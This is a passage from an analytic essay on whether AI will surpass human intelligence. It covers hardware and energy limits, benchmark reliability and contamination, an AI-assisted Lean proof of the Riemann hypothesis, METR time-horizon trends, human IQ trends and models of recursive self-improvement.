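Nearly all of today's chips use CMOS, a technology that represents information as electric charge and loses most of the energy as heat every time a transistor switches. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. Their simulation combined the smallest plausible values for the energy used per switch, the number of switches per operation, the length of the wires and the voltage, allowing for uncertainty in each.

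Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. At the central figure, a machine that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would draw less than four watts, about a fifth of what a brain uses. One that needed 10²¹ would draw only about 3.4 megawatts.

AI chips may reach the limit within a couple of decades. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the chips' energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, they would achieve a 200-fold gain over the H100 21 years after its release, in the early 2040s.

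Wires are a large part of the problem. By the same paper's rough figures, reading a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing a calculation with it. Smaller transistors use less energy per calculation, but charging a millimetre of wire takes about as much energy as it did fifteen years ago.

The estimate applies only to CMOS and leaves out reversible computing, analogue chips, chips that calculate inside their own memory, and optical connections. Any of these might do better, though none has yet replaced CMOS for large-scale AI.

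### Electricity, chips, data and money

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training ever larger models: electricity, chip production, training data, and delays in passing signals between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip production. A run of that size would be roughly 10,000 times larger than the one that produced GPT-4, and reaching it would require the largest training runs to grow almost fourfold every year from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2030.

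Electricity has been a small part of the cost of computing so far. Running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the price of the chip. If chips became much cheaper, however, electricity would set a minimum price for computing that no improvement in manufacturing could lower. The total supply of electricity is a more distant limit. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 trillion watts on average, enough to run five billion H100s. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, those chips would have more than half the computing power of all human brains combined.

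People used to worry more about a shortage of training data. *Will scaling work*, an older dialogue between a believer in larger models and a sceptic, includes the objection that there might be 100,000 times less text than is needed to train a human-level system. The believer expects systems to generate their own training data, and the sceptic doubts that this will work.

It has worked well in programming. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes asking an AI model to find and fix a bug in code that had no known bug. The model usually found something worth improving, and its attempts became training data for a smaller model. With 51 kinds of bug to ask about, a program with 1,000 functions yields 51,000 examples. The smaller model eventually matched the one that produced the examples and, with enough data, outperformed it on that particular code.

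This is harder in fields where it's difficult to tell a good attempt from a bad one, so a lack of data could limit machines more in politics or medicine than in programming. But people learn from far less data than machines do, which is evidence that no fundamental shortage exists. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words, while large language models train on more than ten trillion.

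### Dettmers's case against general AI

Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that hardware limits rule out both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and an expert on running large models on limited hardware. He holds this view even though he uses AI heavily and recommends that others do too.

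His argument starts from the difficulty of moving data. As transistors shrink, calculation gets cheaper faster than memory does, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area, and extra calculating power is useless if the memory can't supply it with data. He says the graphics processing units (GPUs) used for AI stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and storing numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

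Like Kurzweil, he thinks that each equal step in ability takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs were improving exponentially, companies could take these steps at a steady cost. Now the cost has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he estimated that this could continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Dan Fu of Together AI, which rents out AI chips, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. He also argued that existing models understate what current hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips and have yet to make full use of the newest clusters. The two men continued the argument in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

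Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but full utilisation would give only a one-time fivefold gain in training. Together with Ho and colleagues' 200-fold gain in efficiency, that would provide 1,000 times as much useful computing for the same electricity. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing, that is enough for three more steps. Dettmers may be wrong about the date but right that better hardware can't keep making up for the growing resources that progress requires. A reader of his essay objected that he had ignored analogue chips, which could change these numbers, but nobody has yet built a large AI system on them.

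The bigger problem with the essay is that Dettmers never estimates how much computing human-level AI would take, so he doesn't show that the end of cheap hardware would keep AI below that level. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, and much of his case against it is that data for training robots is expensive and that most of the remaining jobs for robots aren't worth automating. But a machine could surpass people at every intellectual task without being able to do physical work.

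He says that humans have reached a physical limit on intelligence because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain. If he is right, this limit does not apply to machines, which can draw on a power station. This supports the argument that machines will overtake us, since it gives a reason to expect human ability to stay roughly flat.

In a forum comment, the user tim_dettmers argued that the brain does far more computing in a given volume than any silicon chip ever could, because silicon that dense would overheat. That may be right, but a machine can be larger than a brain.

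His own coding project also counts against the idea that progress depends on more hardware. His team began it with 32 GPUs, and he writes in the essay that small companies have reached frontier performance without huge resources. He would answer that such gains also shrink, since new ideas mostly refine old ones, but that argument is about research rather than chips.

### Where a ceiling could lie below the human level

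Neither the Landauer limit nor Lloyd's limit could keep machines below human intelligence. The limit on CMOS could, but only if matching a brain took vastly more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely. Signal delay and slow experiments restrict how far a machine could surpass people, and how soon.

Money is a more serious obstacle, because companies may be using methods that need far more computing than a brain does. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and human-level AI would take a million times as much computing with today's methods. A 1,000-fold gain from better chips and better use of them would bring the price down to $1 trillion, which a few governments could afford. If human-level AI took a billion times as much computing, the price even with the same gain would be $1,000 trillion, about nine times the world's annual output. Progress by those methods would then stop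 below the human level.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth, because it's unclear how much computing today's methods would need. In either case, the limit would come from the methods rather than physics. People learn using 20 watts and a tiny fraction of the text that language models need, so a much more efficient method is physically possible. If today's methods do reach such a limit, machines will overtake people only if researchers find a better method.

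## Tests of machines against people

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had managed to prove since it was proposed in 1859. Yet no robot can do all the household jobs that an eight-year-old can. Whether machines have surpassed people depends on which tasks count and which people the machines are compared with.

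### What would count as surpassing people

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. It compares the system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
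| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

This is a harder standard than matching an average person. The average person can't translate Polish, so a machine could outperform them by translating a few sentences. To count as Competent, it would have to match a typical Polish translator.

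Morris and colleagues place the chess program Stockfish, a narrow system, at the top level. They judge general systems on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as only Emerging. They don't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must pass, so two people can accept the scheme and still disagree about a rating.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test scores AI systems out of ten on each of ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, drawn from a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.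 Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a severe weakness, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia.

The scheme is good for finding where machines still trail an educated adult, but it doesn't measure how far ahead they are elsewhere. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject.

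### Games without instructions and problems for experts

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tests that are easy for people but hard for machines. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small video games with no instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, so memorised facts are little help. Human testers solved every game, though no tester had to solve them all.

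The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number a capable person took on first seeing the game. The foundation squares this ratio, so a machine that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent for that level. In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 per cent. Two very different machines could get roughly that score. One would finish every level with a quarter more actions than the person, and the other would match the person in five-eighths of the games and fail the rest.

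Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and manages its memory. OpenAI designed that harness's memory features, while the lower score comes from a harness that the foundation uses for every model. The lower score is therefore the right one for comparing models. But better memory software is a legitimate way for a machine to match people, provided that the software also helps with other tasks.

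FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the test, keeping 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra solved all but one of these, and then the last one. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to compare the strongest models.

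The human baseline for FrontierMath comes from an easier selection of its problems. *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025) reports that Epoch gave 23 of them to about 40 strong students and mathematicians, who worked in eight teams for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19 per cent, and the teams together solved 35 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly small model, solved 22 per cent. The teams would surely have done better with a week, so the contest was partly a test of speed.

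OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to many of the original problems, which is a reason to want other evidence of what its models can do.

### How scores go wrong

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming ability, measures whether a model can fix real faults in published software, using the software's own tests to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified results. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In some cases, correct repairs failed the tests. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, because both the problems and the solutions were public.

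Bad tests understate a capable model's ability, and memorised solutions overstate a weak one's. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16 per cent. A score far above 84 per cent would therefore be suspicious, because the model would have to pass tests that a correct repair might fail.

SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to limit leaks, uses longer problems, including some from private commercial software. At its release, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of that gap reflects harder problems, but nobody has worked out how much.

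Researchers can detect leaked questions by hiding one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asking the model to fill it in. Someone who knew the subject could hardly guess which wrong answers the examiner had chosen, but some commercial models reproduced the missing one.

Companies can also pick their best result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model there before a release. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would typically be about 20 points too high.

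None of this explains the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation tests models on games it doesn't publish. Although the audits are a good reason to discount high scores on old public tests, they are weak evidence that the models' abilities aren't real.

A more serious worry is that a model may do well on tests and badly at the job. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, both models have since been superseded, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents had no automatic way to check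 whether their research was good, and the same is true of most research.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is different because a computer can check a proof. Using unsolved problems also avoids most of the trouble with test answers leaking into training data, since a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

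One result in the release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers thin out as one counts upwards. There are 78,498 primes below a million. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the standard estimate as about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, this estimate can't be wrong by more than about 550, and a similar limit applies however far one counts. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose important zeros all lie in a strip of the complex plane between 0 and 1. He conjectured that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, at 1/2.

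OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of the zeta function in the critical strip stay at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann result in his lifetime and called the new proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

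Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, declared the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. They had looked for several ways in which it could go wrong:

- The code might prove something easier than the Riemann hypothesis. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.
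- It might work only on his computer. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Lean itself might have a fault that let a false proof through. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof too. Two of them come with their own mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false one.
- The files might contain malicious code that interfered with the checking. The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, which such code could not reach.

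An error like the one in Kempe's map-colouring proof would have almost no chance of surviving this checking. Some newspapers were still calling the proof unverified days later, but they were out of date. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 modules himself. The verified code also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, an important family, but not for every family that mathematicians care about.

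The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not yet decided whether to award it. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. They date from what its president called a "pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The proof is correct, but hardly anyone knows why it works. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put it at about 60,000. Much of that is padding. According to Datta, one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the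 original.

Claude's share of the work on the proof is harder to determine. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. But Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof with an ordinary user or on its own.

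A problem with no public solution can also have been partly solved in private. OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports accusations that the company used unpublished work that mathematicians had typed into its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this. If it did happen, it would be a new kind of leak, and outsiders could hardly detect it.

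In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest thing they do with their minds. I would make a narrower claim. Yates also says that the mathematician's job may be changing, now that machines can produce proofs in bulk.

Machines seem to be better than people at finding proofs, at least when an expert guides them, but people still choose most of the problems and have to work out what the proofs mean.

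The mathematician Eugenia Cheng denies that the result is mathematics. In a passage The Week quotes, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. That's a fair point about what mathematicians value, but it doesn't affect whether machines surpass people at reaching the summit, which is the test under a definition based on performance.

### Whether superintelligence has arrived

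Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed the world to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out an argument by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang thinks the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have devised. He says most researchers would agree that AI research is much less demanding, and concludes that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate it. According to this argument, models still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to greatly surpass people in every field.

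This argument assumes that anyone who can solve the hardest problems can also solve all the easier ones. Kelly's squirrel and the two rejected research papers are reminders that abilities don't work that way. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and Claude could use a computer to check. An AI researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether the result means anything. Wang may be right that models will learn to do this, but the Riemann proof is weak evidence for it. The remaining gaps he lists also include much of the daily work of scientists and engineers.

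Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk by pointing to driving and robots (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he wrote, but despite billions of hours of training data, no car has reached "level 5", the ability to drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could manage. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

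Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Data from one taxi company, Waymo, support the second objection. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its cars' driving with human driving in the same cities, and found that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. So machines can be safer than people on the roads where they operate and still be unable to drive everywhere people can.

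Both schemes for defining AGI leave out physical skill, so the clumsiness of robots doesn't count against Musk's claim. LeCun's remark about the 20 hours is a stronger objection, because learning a new skill from little experience is an intellectual ability, and Morris and colleagues include it. Superintelligence would have to cover almost every intellectual field, so Musk is wrong that it is already here, but LeCun's examples don't rule it out in the future.

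Wang doesn't think superintelligence is inevitable. He complains of a "particular form of lazy thinking" among people in the AI industry, who assume it is coming and ask only how to build it safely.

### Whether human ability stands still

Harris's picture of crossing lines depends on human ability staying roughly flat, but scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that average IQ rose by about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. This rise is called the *Flynn effect*, after the researcher James Flynn. It doesn't appear in reported averages because publishers rescale their tests to keep the average at 100.

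Flynn thought that scores had risen by 28 points a century because schooling and modern work had taught people to reason about abstract categories, which raises test scores. He didn't believe that the rise was all a gain in intelligence. If it were, the average person of 1910 would have had an IQ in the low 70s by today's standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and the letters of ordinary people from the time show otherwise.

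The Flynn effect can't be counted on to continue, because in some countries it has already reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose until the men born in about 1975 and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers in the same families, so it can't be the result of less intelligent parents having more children. In the United States, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) found that adults' scores fell between 2006 and 2018 in three kinds of reasoning and rose in a fourth, rotating shapes in the mind.

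Biology might offer larger gains in intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by creating several embryos through IVF and choosing the one whose genes predict the highest IQ. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos of the same parents. The expected gain from choosing among n embryos is then 7.5 points times the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the mean.

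| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. The figures also depend on geneticists being able to read the relevant genes almost perfectly. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) used the genetic predictors available at the time and estimated a realistic gain of about 2.5 IQ points.

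Repeated selection would have a much larger effect. If scientists could turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed several generations in a laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of 10 embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Nobody can yet do this in humans. Even if someone managed it tomorrow, the first children would be a tiny part of the population and would need about 20 years to become researchers, during which machines could also improve.

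Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with machines, but brain implants so far restore lost abilities and don't add new ones. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant in a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. A computer used recordings from her brain to turn her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

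A faster connection to a computer might not help a healthy person think faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that people make decisions and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second. If they are right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and a faster connection would not remove it.

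### People working with machines

People might also keep up without changing their brains, as Deutsch suggested, by using computers for tasks they can't do themselves. This works only if a person with an AI does better than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

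In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who used only their normal resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. Access to it barely improved the doctors' scores, presumably because they didn't know when to trust it. Training might fix that, but a doctor who always deferred to GPT-4 would add nothing to its diagnoses.

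In chess, people working with computers could beat the best programs for some years. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and when. Programs later became so strong that a human partner who overruled one was usually making a mistake.

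## Whether progress is slowing

To judge whether machines will level off below people, researchers need scores they can compare over many years, which most tests don't provide. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI systems master a new test almost as soon as it appears, and that scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Two organisations have built measures that stay useful for longer. On both, progress sped up around 2024, with no sign of a slowdown since.

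### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what it calls a *time horizon*. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take anywhere from a second to many hours. It then gives an AI system the same tasks and works out how long a task can be before the system fails half the time. A system that completes half of the tasks that take people an hour has a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour.

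| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR published the first four values in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered some recent ones by up to 20 per cent. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months. METR found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole series, which starts in 2019. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so this series can't show whether progress has slowed since the spring of 2026.

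Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to the rate METR has measured.

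Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures, including these two, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch links this to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach a working month (167 hours) in May 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. If it doubles every seven months instead, it will reach them in the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2030. So even a large error in the growth rate moves these dates by only about one or two years, provided that growth continues.

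Even then, the machine would fail at half of such tasks. METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's tasks can also be clearly stated and scored, unlike much of what people do at work. Second Thoughts argues that the trend is little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

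### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Many things that grow exponentially at first follow an S-curve, in which growth slows and levels off near a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. The standard kind, the logistic curve, falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5 per cent of the ceiling it is only 5 per cent lower. That gap is smaller than METR's March correction for some models. A quantity that started out doubling every four months would go from 5 per cent of the ceiling to half of it in about 17 months.

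The speed of computer processors has levelled off. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second. By 2004 the company sold one that ran at 3.8 billion, so speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years. Had that rate continued, processors would now run at more than a trillion cycles a second. The fastest ones in personal computers run at about six billion, because higher speeds produce too much heat. Computers still kept improving, because manufacturers put several processors on each chip.

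World population also shows how extending a curve can mislead. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which population growth kept accelerating until the number of people became infinite in 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

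The measured trends are good evidence that AI has not yet levelled off, but poor evidence about where it will, because a ceiling, if there is one, won't show up in the data until machines are fairly close to it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Sceptics also have reason to expect a slowdown if each advance takes more research than the last. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Korea Times, 2026) reports a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

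Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where people catch the easy fish first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. He expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

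He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process, as Kelly said of waiting for experiments. Chalmers's imaginary being, which does the work of the Manhattan Project in a second, could have designed the bomb at once, but it would still have had to wait for the plants to make uranium and plutonium. According to The Korea Times, those plants accounted for 80 per cent of the project's cost, and the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists worked, for 4 per cent.

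Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, but few people would claim they did.

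He uses Bloom's figures against Bostrom, who argued that the speed of AI progress equals the design effort put into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom supported a fast rise by saying that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. But as Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper explains, the industry kept up that pace only by spending vastly more on research.

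This is a strong case against taking an intelligence explosion for granted, but a much weaker one against machines overtaking people, which Thorstad doesn't use it to dispute. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and attacks the claim that they would then quickly exceed it by orders of magnitude. In the chip industry, chips kept improving exponentially even as research productivity fell eighteen-fold over four decades, because the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year.

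### When AI does the research

The number of human researchers can't grow indefinitely, but AI systems that did research could add to the research effort as they improved. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the returns on this reinvestment as the key issue. Whether progress would then slow depends on the *returns to research*, meaning how many times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

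By Bloom's figures, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. If cumulative effort grew by about as much, each doubling of it brought roughly five doublings of density, a return of about 5. So ideas can become much harder to find while returns to research stay far above 1.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, and that doubling their performance doubles the research effort. The second assumption is a form of the proportionality thesis, so it may be false. Suppose also that each doubling of performance makes the next one twice as hard, which is what modellers mean by an exponent of 1. With returns of r, twice the effort does 2ʳ times as much work in a month, so each doubling of performance takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ times as long as the one before.

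Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if returns are 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if they are 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research | Second doubling | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 30 years | 273 years |

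With returns of 1.2, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, though real machines would reach a physical limit first. Thorstad quotes figures from one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures match returns of about 1.8.

With returns of 0.7, growth slows but never stops. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the machines still reach the human level after a finite number of doublings, however far away it is. The machines that gained 20 points, then 10, then 5 never passed 90 because each gain was half the one before. Diminishing returns of this kind only delay the crossing, though a delay of 273 years leaves a long time for something else to intervene.

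The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If doubling the effort exactly doubles the work done, and the diminishing returns all come from problems getting harder, the two ratios are 0.89 and 1.35, and the dividing line is still 1. A more serious limitation is that the model has no ceiling and no step that can't be sped up, so it isn't evidence against the view that AI research has either.

*75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* estimates that the computing used for training has grown fivefold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms threefold, for a combined gain of 15-fold a year. It predicts an intelligence explosion if such trends continue. But if progress depends on fivefold annual growth in computing, it will slow when chips, electricity or money run short, unless AI research makes up the difference.

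### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026 Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. If this contribution is the same as returns to research in the model, those returns are now between 0.1 and 0.2, and each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last.

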